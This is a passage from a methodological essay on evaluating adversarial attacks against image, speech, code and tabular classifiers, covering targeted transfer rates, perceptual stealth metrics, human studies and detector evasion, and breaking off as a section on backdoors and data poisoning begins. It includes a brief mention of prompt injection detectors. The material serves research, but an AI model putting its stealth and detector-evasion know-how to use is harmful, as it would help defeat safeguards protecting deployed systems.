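Cross-entropy is the best loss in the table for the runner-up class and the worst for every other rank. For the last-ranked class, its success rate is less than half that of the logit loss. An experimenter who tested only the runner-up class, the easiest target, would therefore have wrongly chosen cross-entropy.

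Gao and colleagues found an even steeper decline on 5,000 images, five from each ImageNet class. Their best attack, built on DenseNet-121 and tried on ResNet-50, succeeded on 38.0% of images when the target class ranked second, 11.2% when it ranked 100th and 1.7% when it ranked last. They ran only 20 iterations, so given Zhao and colleagues' results, the attack could probably have done better at every rank with more. I trust the direction of the decline more than the exact success rates.

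With random targets, the same attack on the same pair of models scored 6.1%, close to its 5.1% for the class ranked 500th, as expected since a random label is on average about halfway down the list. Gao and colleagues object to random targets because they make results fluctuate, and recommend giving every image a target of the same rank. This makes the images more comparable, but few real attackers would choose a target by its rank. Another solution is to make every attack use the same fixed list of targets, like the one supplied with the 2017 competition images.

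### Targeted transfer since then

By 2022, attackers with many surrogates could often hit an assigned target without any feedback from the model under attack. The first query of BASES, sent before it adjusted the weight given to each surrogate, succeeded on 54% of images for VGG-19 and 75.5% for DenseNet-121. Attacks still worked better on models that resembled the surrogates. When Cai and colleagues tried a sequence of stored images on a large vision transformer, whose design differs from that of most of the surrogates, the success rate rose from 18% at the start of the sequence to 63% by the end.

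Much higher numbers appear in Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, who transferred attacks between 20 image classifiers. Their average rates for targeted attacks run from 75% to 94%. But they never state whether a targeted attack had to produce the chosen label or just any wrong one, and some of the results are hard to believe under the stricter count:

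| Attack | Targeted, after transfer | Untargeted, after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent (an iterative attack) | 75% | 46% |
| Fast gradient sign | 83% | 64% |
| Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack | 93% | 93% |

In Carlini and Wagner's test, the single-step fast gradient sign method reached a random target on 2% of ImageNet images, with full access to the model and no limit on the size of the change. So it is unlikely to reach a chosen label 83% of the time on an unseen model.

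The figures make more sense if any wrong label counted as a success. An untargeted search may stop just across the nearest boundary, which another model may not share, while a targeted search often has to move the image further and so may cause more errors after transfer. This is only an inference. The paper's figures for projected gradient descent also conflict, since the lowest untargeted rate on any network can't be 75%, as the text states, if the average is 46%.

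These results do not support a single current figure for targeted transfer. In 2026, a rate above 50% is quite believable when the attacker's surrogate models resemble the attacked model. A rate above 80% for a single-step attack is a reason to check what the researchers counted.

### How specific the target is

Targets also differ in how specific they are. A targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier aims for one of ten classes, while an attack on a speech recogniser may aim for a whole sentence. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) puts the number of possible five-word English transcriptions at about 10²⁶ (170,000 words to the fifth power). The paper suggests that more specific targets transfer less well because the attack has to exploit more features, all of which the two models must share.

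They tested this on images by making the target more specific. The attack tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier rank its top few classes in a given order, such as "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third. With only the top class specified, the attack transferred more than 30% of the time. As the list grew, the rate fell close to 10%, about the rate expected from random outputs. Success on the model used to build the attack stayed above 95% throughout, so a white-box test would not have shown the drop.

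The speech attack used a less specific target, since the transcription only had to begin with the extra word "But". It transferred 18% of the time on average across 20 pairs of models, while an earlier study had found 0% transfer for full-sentence targets. This is weaker evidence than the image test because it compares one study's models with another's.

Long outputs also allow partial success. Olivier and colleagues score attacks by word error rate (WER), the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct a transcription, divided by the number of words in the reference sentence:

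targeted success = max(1 − WER against the target sentence, 0)

untargeted success = min(WER against the true sentence, 1)

If the target is "open the front door" and the model returns "open the back door", one word in four is wrong and the targeted score is 75%. An average of 75% could therefore mean that the attack never produced the full target sentence. The untargeted measure is stricter than the one for images, because getting one word wrong in a ten-word sentence scores only 10%.

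In the main test, attacks were built on 85 short recordings and tried on 12 other speech models. The untargeted score was 100% on eight models, while the targeted score on those eight ranged from 19.7% to 80.9%. All eight had first been trained on unlabelled audio by predicting hidden parts of it. Targeted scores were below 8% on the four models without this training. Scores based on characters need a different baseline from scores based on words, because two unrelated sentences already score about 15% to 20% when compared by character.

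### Testing the claim that targeted attacks are harder

With a perfect search and the same budget, a targeted attack can never succeed more often than an untargeted one. How much harder it is in practice depends on the attack, as Cai and colleagues found on VGG-19 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255:

| Attack | Targeted success | Untargeted success | Mean queries, targeted | Mean queries, untargeted |
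|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | almost 0% | 93.5% | not reported | 156 |
| ODS | 49.0% | 99.9% | 261 | 38 |
| GFCS | 89.1% | 100% | 101 | 14 |
| TREMBA | 89.2% | 99.7% | 92 | 2.4 |
| BASES | 95.9% | 99.8% | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The untargeted rates are all within seven percentage points of each other, while the targeted rates cover nearly the whole scale. TREMBA's targeted rate is not strictly comparable with the others. The attack needs a separately trained image generator for each target class, so the researchers ran it with six classes that already had one.

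Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with 100 images and measured targeted and untargeted success on the same altered images. The logit attack scored 18% targeted and 51% untargeted, and cross-entropy scored 7% and 51%. The gap is again large, but the definitions are unusual because the service returns a list of labels. A targeted attack succeeded if the target appeared anywhere in the top ten, and an untargeted attack succeeded only if the correct class no longer appeared in the list. The target and the correct class could both appear, so a targeted success was not always an untargeted one. Cai and colleagues reported 91% untargeted success on the same service, counting any change to the top label as a success. This easier criterion may explain part of the difference from 51%.

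The size of the gap is harder to interpret in Capozzi, D'Elia and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems*. The models in this study compare two pieces of compiled program code and return a similarity score from 0 to 1. A targeted attack adds instructions that never run, to make one function resemble a chosen other function. An untargeted attack adds them to make a function look unlike its original self. The highest success rates for the researchers' main black-box attack were:

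| Model | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (a code-similarity model, unrelated to Google's) | 27.5% | 53.9% |
| GMN | 59.7% | 91.6% |
| SAFE | 60.7% | 90.6% |

A targeted attack had to raise the similarity to at least 0.8, while an untargeted attack had to lower it from 1 to 0.5 or less. In the researchers' measurements, pairs of functions that really were similar averaged 0.79, and dissimilar pairs averaged 0.37. The targeted attack therefore had to reach the average for similar pairs, but the untargeted attack could succeed with a score well above the average for dissimilar pairs. An untargeted threshold of 0.37 would have been more comparable to the targeted one, and would have lowered the untargeted success rates by an unknown amount.

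Capozzi and colleagues varied both thresholds and found untargeted attacks more successful at every setting they tried, but they never set the untargeted threshold below 0.46. Successful untargeted attacks also needed fewer added instructions than targeted ones, about 11 against 44 on Gemini, though this comparison depends on the same thresholds. Untargeted attacks probably do succeed more often, but how much more often is uncertain.

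Other choices also changed the gap between targeted and untargeted results. With the researchers' white-box attack, the peaks on Gemini were 31.6% and 39.5%, a gap of only about eight points. Choosing target functions of about the same length as the original raised the black-box attack's targeted peak on SAFE from 60.7% to 83.4%, but lowered it on the other two models.

The main apparent counterexample comes from Klause and Bunzel. When they tested attacks on the same network used to build them, the average success rate was 87.060% for targeted attacks and 87.066% for untargeted ones. However, their transfer results suggest that they counted any wrong label as a success in both groups. If so, the near tie shows only that both kinds of attack cause errors about equally often, and the rates don't measure how often an attacker gets a chosen label.

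### When the two rates can share a table

Targeted and untargeted success rates can go in the same table if both use the same model, inputs, denominator and budgets, and only the chosen output counts as a targeted success. If success depends on a score such as similarity or word error, the two thresholds also need to be comparably strict. The caption should state how the researchers chose the targets and whether both rates come from the same altered inputs or from separate attacks. Both kinds of attack should run until their success rates level off, which may take far longer for targeted attacks.

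Readers can then rank attacks within each column. They should rank one attack's targeted rate against another's untargeted rate only when the targeted rate is higher. Suppose that, under matched conditions, attack A produces the chosen label on 80% of inputs and attack B causes any error on 60%. Each of A's successes is also an error, so A causes errors on at least 80% of inputs and is the better untargeted attack as well. If A's targeted rate were 50%, the comparison would be inconclusive, because A might cause errors on 50% to 100% of inputs.

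## Measuring how visible a change to an image is

An attack's success rate does not measure whether anyone would notice the change to the image. Most papers give every attack the same L-infinity budget, often 8/255 or 16/255, and treat all the altered images as equally hard to spot. But this budget does not limit how many pixel values change or account for what the image shows.

### What the measures compute

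*Full-reference* measures compare the altered image with the original. The best known is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared change per value, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. If an attack changes every pixel of a grey image by 16, the MSE is 16² = 256 and the PSNR is about 24 dB. If it changes only a quarter of the pixels by 16, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is about 30 dB. The L-infinity norm is 16 in both cases. For a single image, PSNR depends only on the L2 norm of the change, so it also ignores where the changes are.

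The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of the picture. In each small patch it compares the average brightness (μ), the spread of brightness (σ) and how closely the two versions vary together (σₓₓ′):

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ (usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on this scale) keep the fraction stable. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, gives the range as −1 to 1, where 1 is the closest match. The table compares the two measures on a smooth patch, such as sky, and a textured one, such as grass. Both patches have an average brightness of 120, but the standard deviation is 10 for the smooth patch and 50 for the textured one.

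| Change | L-infinity | PSNR | SSIM, smooth | SSIM, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by 16 | 16 | 24 dB | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Every pixel up or down by 16 at random | 16 | 24 dB | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| A quarter of pixels up or down by 16 at random | 16 | 30 dB | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Brightening and speckling give the same PSNR, but speckling halves the SSIM of the smooth patch and barely changes that of the textured one. This fits the common experience that texture hides noise. But SSIM barely changes when brightness shifts evenly, and it misses many colour changes when researchers compute it on a greyscale copy.

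Colour difference (ΔE) measures how different two colours look. Its current version, CIEDE2000, weights differences in lightness, colour intensity and hue to match how people judge colours. Researchers usually average it over all pixels, so a visible stripe can score the same as scattered dots.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal features at several layers. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS can detect patterns that pixel-by-pixel measures miss, but it has the weaknesses of the network it uses, including vulnerability to adversarial examples.

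*No-reference* scores such as NIQE and CLIP-IQA rate the altered image alone. They suit cases where the observer never sees the original, but they can't distinguish the attack's damage from blur already in the photograph.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two whole sets of images. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features that the classifier Inception-v3 computes for the originals, fits another for the altered images, and measures how far apart the two are:

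FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½)

In this formula, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the features. FID does not compare each altered image with its original. It also depends on a classifier, Inception-v3, so an attack that disrupts this classifier particularly well may raise FID without making the changes easier for a person to see.

### Unequal changes within the same bound

*Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) compares how fully different attacks use an L-infinity budget of 16. It reports the root mean square error (RMSE), which is 16 if every value changes by the full amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, had an RMSE of about 7, which corresponds to a PSNR of roughly 31 dB. Its momentum variants reached about 12 (roughly 27 dB). The single-step fast gradient sign method was close to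 the maximum of 16 (roughly 24 dB) because it pushes nearly every value to the limit.

They then built attacks with seven optimisation rules on four surrogate models and tested them on nine other models. The rules that made larger changes mostly transferred better. Adding a reward for larger changes raised the success rate of every rule, and stopping every attack at an RMSE of 15 made the rules' success rates nearly equal. Part of the apparent advantage of momentum therefore comes from using more of the perturbation budget. This result may not extend to attacks that compute the gradient differently, because the seven rules differ only in how they turn gradients into steps.

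*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in commercial image-recognition services from Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Misclassification had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 size of a change, but at most 0.41 with its L-infinity size. To test this directly, the researchers randomly added or subtracted 0.1 from every value (about 25 on the 255 scale), redrawing the noise up to 1,000 times until it fooled a surrogate model.

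| Service | Random noise with the largest possible L2 size | Average of nine attacks on ResNet surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | 23.2% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | 19.3% |
| Alibaba | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| Amazon | 16.5% | 7.1% |

The noise used no gradients, yet it caused more errors than the attacks did on average, though many of them changed the images much less. The error rates cover every image sent, including any the service would have misclassified anyway. Noise this strong has a PSNR of only 20 dB, so it is hardly stealthy, but the result shows that attacks with the same L-infinity norm can differ greatly in strength.

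### A benchmark of 23 transfer attacks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the largest comparison of visibility under one budget in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (journal version 2025). They compared 23 untargeted transfer attacks with plain PGD, all with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images that four standard networks classified correctly. In the main test, they built the attacks on ResNet-50 and tried them on three other convolutional networks, a vision transformer and 11 defences, including Google's commercial service.

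They sorted the attacks into five families. The first stabilises the gradient with momentum, the second averages it over transformed copies of the image, the third disrupts a network's internal features, the fourth modifies the surrogate model, and the fifth trains a separate network to generate the changes.

They gave the attacks within each family equal settings, which overturned some published rankings. For example, the VT attack averages over noisy copies of the image, while the older DI attack resizes and pads it. In one test, VT scored 68.6% with 20 copies and DI scored 65.4% with one, but DI reached 76.5% when it also used 20.

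They measured visibility with five indices. These are the results for PGD and six of the attacks, with success rates on Inception-v3:

| Attack | Success | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | ΔE (lower is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) | FID (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.662 | 0.175 | 34 |
| MI (momentum) | 55.8% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.901 | 0.290 | 48 |
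| DI (transformed copies) | 69.8% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.666 | 0.176 | 66 |
| RFA (modified surrogate) | 81.1% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.906 | 0.226 | 60 |
| FIA (internal features) | 88.4% | 26.5 | 0.647 | 0.755 | 0.225 | 140 |
| CDA (generator) | 97.8% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 1.022 | 0.337 | 1,099 |
| GAPF (generator) | 99.2% | 25.4 | 0.641 | 0.846 | 0.250 | 215 |

All 23 attacks scored worse than PGD on PSNR, colour difference, LPIPS and FID. All except RFA also scored worse on SSIM. Both versions of RFA scored better, probably because its changes are smooth and leave edges intact. The generator attacks were among the most successful and the most visible. CDA's PSNR is close to 24 dB, the minimum for this budget, which implies that it changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed.

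Zhao and colleagues conclude that stealth may conflict with transferability. The trend is clear, but DI is an important exception. Its success rate was 26 percentage points higher than PGD's, with almost identical scores on four of the five indices. Its FID was much higher, which is worse, but this may partly reflect how well the attack disrupts Inception-v3. DI also shows that the size of the change does not fully explain transfer, although Chen and colleagues found near-equal success rates at a fixed RMSE.

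The finding also applies only to attacks with equal budgets. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* that PGD looks cleaner mainly because it rarely succeeds, and that stronger attacks look better than PGD when their budgets are reduced until their success rates match PGD's. The benchmark's figures support this. With half of PGD's budget, DI had a higher success rate on Inception-v3 (46.4% against 43.6%) and much better scores on every index except FID, where the two were close.

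The researchers also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of altered images and choose the one with higher visual quality or mark them as similar. The students rated the generator attacks lowest, which supports the indices. However, the pairs came from only ten original photographs, and the students judged quality, not whether they would have suspected an attack. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify which attack had been used on an image. It was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% for guessing, so attacks with the same budget leave different traces.

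### What people notice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, asked people directly whether they could spot attacks. They implemented 20 attacks on six image datasets. Half were evasion attacks, with a default budget of 8 where one was needed, and half were *backdoor* attacks, which plant a trigger that a tampered model responds to. They collected 1,526 questionnaires, mostly with 20 images or pairs each, from computer science students in three settings:

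| What the observer could see | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original beside the altered image | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points |
| Three other clean images from the dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points |
| No reference | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points |

Liu and colleagues cite the rise from 62.2% to 67.9% as evidence against the claim that people unfamiliar with a dataset are easier to fool. But these observers also flagged nearly twice as many clean images, so they seem to have been more suspicious rather than better at telling altered images from clean ones.

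Observers noticed most of the attacks either way. With the original alongside, they detected 17 of the 23 tested versions more than 70% of the time, and they spent a median of only 91 seconds on 20 pairs. Evasion attacks that spread noise over the whole image were harder to detect than most, but observers still detected them 62% of the time. The hardest to detect were Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack and WaNet, a backdoor that slightly warps the image. Observers detected one 23% of the time and the other 29%.

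Observers noticed the Instagram attack, a backdoor that applies a photo filter, in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons but in only 33% to 39% of cases when they couldn't see the original. Its average PSNR, 12.6 dB, was the worst of all the attacks because the filter changes the image a great deal, but a filtered photograph doesn't look suspicious on its own.

The researchers also compared 24 numerical measures with the detection rates. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation for five of them, where 1 would mean that a measure ordered the attacks exactly as the observers' results did:

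| Measure | Original alongside | Other clean images | No reference | Noise attacks only, other clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| L-infinity | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Most of these measures predict people's reactions to noise attacks fairly well. L-infinity does not, partly because many of these attacks shared the same budget and so hardly differed in L-infinity. The results suggest that L2 is a reasonable guide for noise, although Mao and colleagues mention a belief that human vision is insensitive to it. No measure worked well across noise, patches and filters when observers did not have the original image for comparison.

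These correlations are between averages for whole attacks. Predicting whether people will notice the change in a single image is harder. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacks without a small norm limit, tested 15 full-reference measures image by image. Even for the best measure, TOPIQ, the correlation with human ratings rarely exceeded 0.3, and for some attacks it was close to zero. The study also found no correlation between an attack's success rate and how hard its changes were to notice, which is another reason not to assume that the trend among the 23 transfer attacks holds for all attacks.

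How visible a change is also depends on the image. Liu and colleagues found noise easier to spot on simple pictures with clean backgrounds than on the more complex photographs in ImageNet. An attack tested mainly on cluttered scenes will therefore seem stealthier than the same attack tested on road signs against a blue sky.

### Why one index is not enough

Dai and colleagues report nine indices: six full-reference measures, two no-reference scores and FID. Their results show that a single index can mislead. At a budget of 16/255, PGD scored better than OPS, a much stronger transfer attack, on eight of the nine. OPS scored better only on NIQE (6.75 against 8.29, where lower is better), so reporting NIQE alone could have made OPS look both stronger and stealthier.

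The researchers' own method, ST, discourages an attack from changing so many values by the maximum allowed. Added to a momentum attack with the same budget, it improved LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198 and PSNR from 26.9 to 29.5 dB, while the success rate rose slightly, from 42.9% to 44.2%. The largest change to any value generally stayed at 16/255, so L-infinity would not have shown the improvement. Added to PGD, ST improved eight indices but made FID worse. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the strength of ST for each attack on the same 1,000 images they used to report the results. They also did not run a human study.

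Another reason to use several indices is that an attacker can manipulate their scores. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, took a reference image and two distorted copies, one of which was closer to the reference according to both people and the measures. They then added an imperceptible change to the closer copy. People's opinion stayed the same, but LPIPS and other measures often rated the other copy as closer. *LipSim* (2023) tested DreamSim, a newer learned measure, on the same kind of choice. Changing the reference image by an L2 distance of 0.5 halved DreamSim's agreement with human judgments, and a distance of 2.0 reduced it to zero.

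This matters most when an attack's objective includes a perceptual measure. If an attack minimises LPIPS, a low LPIPS score is weak evidence that people will not notice the change, because the attack may have exploited flaws in LPIPS. A fairer test uses measures that the attack did not optimise, preferably of a different type.

Averages also need to cover the same images for each attack, or a weak attack may look stealthier than it is, as with some of Carlini and Wagner's mean distances. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) avoids this problem by using only the images on which both versions of an attack succeeded when it compares their scores on LPIPS and DISTS, another learned measure. It still calculates success rates on all 766 images that the model originally classified correctly.

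Even good scores on several indices don't show that a change is invisible, because none of the indices has an agreed threshold for what people can see. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at a budget of 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. It cautiously describes the lowest budget as having the least measured distortion, and does not call any of the changes imperceptible.

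### When to ask people, and how

Numerical measures are enough to support a claim about the size of a change, and usually to rank similar noise attacks roughly. Showing that people won't notice an attack requires a human study, as does comparing different kinds of change, such as noise and a colour filter, or attacks whose ranking depends on the measure used.

Researchers first have to decide whether the observer can see the original image. Someone checking a copied dataset against the original can compare images side by side, but a moderator looking at an uploaded photograph has no original, so a side-by-side test would exaggerate the risk that the moderator would notice the change.

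The study also needs unaltered images, or identical pairs in a side-by-side test, because a detection rate is hard to interpret without the rate of false alarms. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which presents an attack on models that take both images and text, showed people 25 altered and 25 clean images. Participants identified 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. If they had also flagged 42% of the clean images at the larger budget, their detection rate would have been no better than guessing. At the smaller budget they also made more mistakes on the clean images, which suggests that they found the two harder to tell apart.

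The instructions given to participants can determine part of the result. In a second test, the same researchers showed each of ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16. They told participants that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious, but all 40 were altered. Participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. This is good evidence that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are to people. But because participants had to pick half the images, the four rates had to average 50% however visible the changes were. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks, but they don't measure how often people would notice any of them.

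The choice of answers offered to participants also matters. *IAP* (2025), which presents an attack confined to a small patch, showed 28 people with machine-learning backgrounds 20 pairs of clean and altered images. They could choose the left image, the right image, "both clean" or "both adversarial". They correctly picked out the new attack in 4.2% of pairs and an older patch attack in 94.5%. That gap is far too large to be caused by the answer options. The 4.2% is harder to interpret, because participants with a faint suspicion could answer "both clean". If they had to choose left or right, they would pick out an invisible attack about 50% of the time, and a rate reliably above that would show that the change was visible.

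Participants also have to be attentive. Liu and colleagues first recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and included pairs of identical images and pairs of completely different images as checks. In 200 questionnaires, workers marked about half of each kind as different, so their answers were almost random. The researchers abandoned the trial and used students instead. Without the checks, they might have reported a detection rate near 50% as a finding about the attacks.

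Every attack should start from the same originals, and there should be enough of them to include both plain and complex scenes. In a test without references, no participant should see two versions of the same original, because the first would serve as a reference for the second. Images should be displayed at the size intended for their use. Liu and colleagues enlarged their smallest images to four times the original size, which may have made some changes easier to see than they would be in a thumbnail.

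## Measuring stealth against detectors, in tables and in poisoned models

Whether an attack goes unnoticed depends on the observer. People, for example, noticed the photo filter mainly when the original was beside it. Other observers include a program that screens inputs, an analyst reading rows of a table and an engineer inspecting a trained model. Each observer calls for different measures of stealth, so anyone who claims an attack is stealthy has to specify the observer.

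### Attacks that succeed and pass the detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Researchers often report its catch rate, the share of altered inputs that it flags. Qin and colleagues consider this insufficient, because an altered input that fails to fool the model does no harm and need not be caught. They propose the *undetected rate*, the share of inputs that both fool the model and pass the detector. If s(x′) is the suspicion score and θ the threshold, the two versions are:

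untargeted undetected rate = #(C(x′) ≠ y and s(x′) ≤ θ) / N

targeted undetected rate = #(C(x′) = y\* and s(x′) ≤ θ) / N

Suppose an attack fools a model on 600 of 1,000 images, a success rate of 60%. If a detector flags half of those 600, the undetected rate is 30%. The table compares this detector, P, with another, Q, when both wrongly flag 5% of clean images:

| | Detector P | Detector Q |
|---|---|---|
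| Successful attacks flagged, out of 600 | 300 | 500 |
| Failed attacks flagged, out of 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 60% |
| Undetected rate | 30% | 10% |

P has the higher catch rate but lets through three times as many successful attacks.

The false-alarm rate has to be stated because a detector that flagged every input would have an undetected rate of zero. One that flagged 5% of inputs at random would have an undetected rate of 57% in this example. Qin and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean validation images exceed it, and *Learning to Verify* (2026) still uses the same rate. That rate may be far too high for a busy service. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, it produces about 50 false alarms for every attack. A threshold with fewer false alarms lets more attacks through, so Qin and colleagues also plot the undetected rate against the false-alarm rate.

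Their detector redraws each image from the network's internal description of the predicted class and flags images that differ too much from the redrawn version. These are the results on MNIST for their best network:

| Attack | Targeted success | Targeted undetected | Untargeted success | Untargeted undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86% | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99% | 2% | 100% | 19% |
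| PGD aimed at the detector too | 50.7% | 33.7% | 88.1% | 37.9% |

The attack with the lowest success rate has the highest undetected rate in both settings. Some of its images looked like the target class, so it was arguably correct for the detector to pass them. Anyone comparing attacks therefore has to state whether each one took the detector into account. Qin and colleagues mention another detector that caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10, until later researchers attacked it directly and cut its detection rate to below 2%.

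Other papers combine success and detection differently. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, and multiplies the attack success rate by the share of successful attacks that pass the detector. It calls one minus the result "robust accuracy". This measure gives credit for errors that the detector flags, so it can be much higher than the usual robust accuracy. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports an end-to-end accuracy, which gives credit for clean inputs that pass the detector and are classified correctly, and for altered inputs that the detector blocks. False alarms lower this figure, but it also depends on the mix of clean and altered inputs. A detector that blocked everything would score 50% on an even mix.

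The catch rate is less misleading when a detector catches strong and weak attacks equally often. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The attacks that two production detectors missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, and the attacks they caught would have succeeded 37% to 46% of the time.

### Changes to a row in a table

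An image has thousands of pixels, but a loan application may have only a dozen entries, few enough for a clerk to read them all. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes four numerical measures of stealth for tables in which each row is a record and each column is a feature, such as age or income. In the formulas, δ is the change to the row, and lower scores on the measures mean a stealthier attack.

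- Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original, usually the L2 norm of δ.
- Sparsity is the number of features changed, or the L0 norm.
- Deviation is √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix of the data. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which is large when a change goes against the way features normally vary together.
- Sensitivity is the sum of |δᵢ|/σᵢ over the numerical features, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. A change to a feature that hardly varies therefore counts for more.

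Suppose income and loan size each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The measures then rank three possible changes differently:

| Change | Proximity (L2) | Sparsity | Sensitivity | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both up by 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Income up by 1, loan size unchanged | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 2.29 |
| Income up by 1, loan size down by 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 4.47 |

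Raising income alone is the stealthiest change by three of the measures. Raising both income and loan size is stealthier by deviation, because people with higher incomes usually take out larger loans.

He and colleagues ran five untargeted attacks on three models and five datasets. They calculated success rates over all inputs, including those the model already misclassified, and the highest rates closely match the models' clean accuracy. Against logistic regression, for example, the fast gradient sign method scored 85% on census data, where clean accuracy was 85%, and 97% on breast cancer data, where it was 98%. Every model had only two classes, so an attack that reversed every prediction would also correct the model's errors, and its success rate would equal the clean accuracy. The best attacks probably came close to this, which would mean they succeeded on nearly all the inputs that the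 models had classified correctly.

At the other extreme, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded only 5% to 26% of the time against a linear support vector classifier. This was within three percentage points of the model's ordinary error rate on every dataset, so the attack achieved almost nothing. It would still have ranked as the stealthiest attack because its changes were tiny, with a mean L2 size of 0.0006 on the census data compared with 0.57 for the fast gradient sign method. He and colleagues avoided this by comparing stealth only among attacks with a success rate of at least 30%.

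These are their results for logistic regression on a diabetes dataset with eight features:

| Attack | Success | Proximity (L2) | Sparsity | Deviation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 75.0% | 0.78 | 7.4 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| DeepFool (a minimum-norm attack) | 78.1% | 0.27 | 7.4 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 75.0% | 0.19 | 8.0 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded as often as the fast gradient sign method while moving inputs a quarter as far, though it changed slightly more features. All the attacks altered nearly every numerical feature, just as image attacks alter nearly every pixel.

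He and colleagues conclude that success and stealth conflict. Part of their evidence is that, for minimum-norm attacks, successful examples had larger changes than unsuccessful ones. But if the attacks reversed nearly every prediction, the "unsuccessful" examples are mostly rows that the model had already misclassified. Such rows tend to lie near the boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to flip the prediction. The difference in the size of the changes may therefore reflect how easy the rows were to flip rather than a conflict between success and stealth.

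*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, extends the work to four models and eleven datasets, again with untargeted attacks only. It converts deviation into an outlier rate, the share of altered rows whose deviation exceeds a statistical threshold. On the census data, three L-infinity attacks had outlier rates at or near 100%, while DeepFool had 20% to 46% and Carlini and Wagner's attack 14% to 34%. The formula compares each row with its own original, so strictly it counts unusual changes rather than unusual rows.

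The benchmark then merges the four measures into one imperceptibility score, where a lower score means a stealthier attack. DeepFool most often combined high success with a low score. Carlini and Wagner's attack was consistently stealthy but often failed, while the L-infinity attacks succeeded but made conspicuous changes.

This ranking calls for caution. The score is based on the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. The researchers chose it to expose a weakness on any one measure, but it does the opposite when lower values are better. Values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 have a harmonic mean of about 0.04, so one excellent result hides three poor ones. The L-infinity attacks also had a budget of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and a smaller budget might have made them stealthier. Some of the reported distances for PGD exceed what that budget allows. On a wine dataset with 11 features,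 the largest possible L2 distance is 0.3 × √11 ≈ 0.99, but the reported average against logistic regression is 1.33.

### Backdoors and clean accuracy

Attackers plant a backdoor in the model, often by poisoning its training data, and usually want the trigger to make the model predict one chosen class. The success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to this class.

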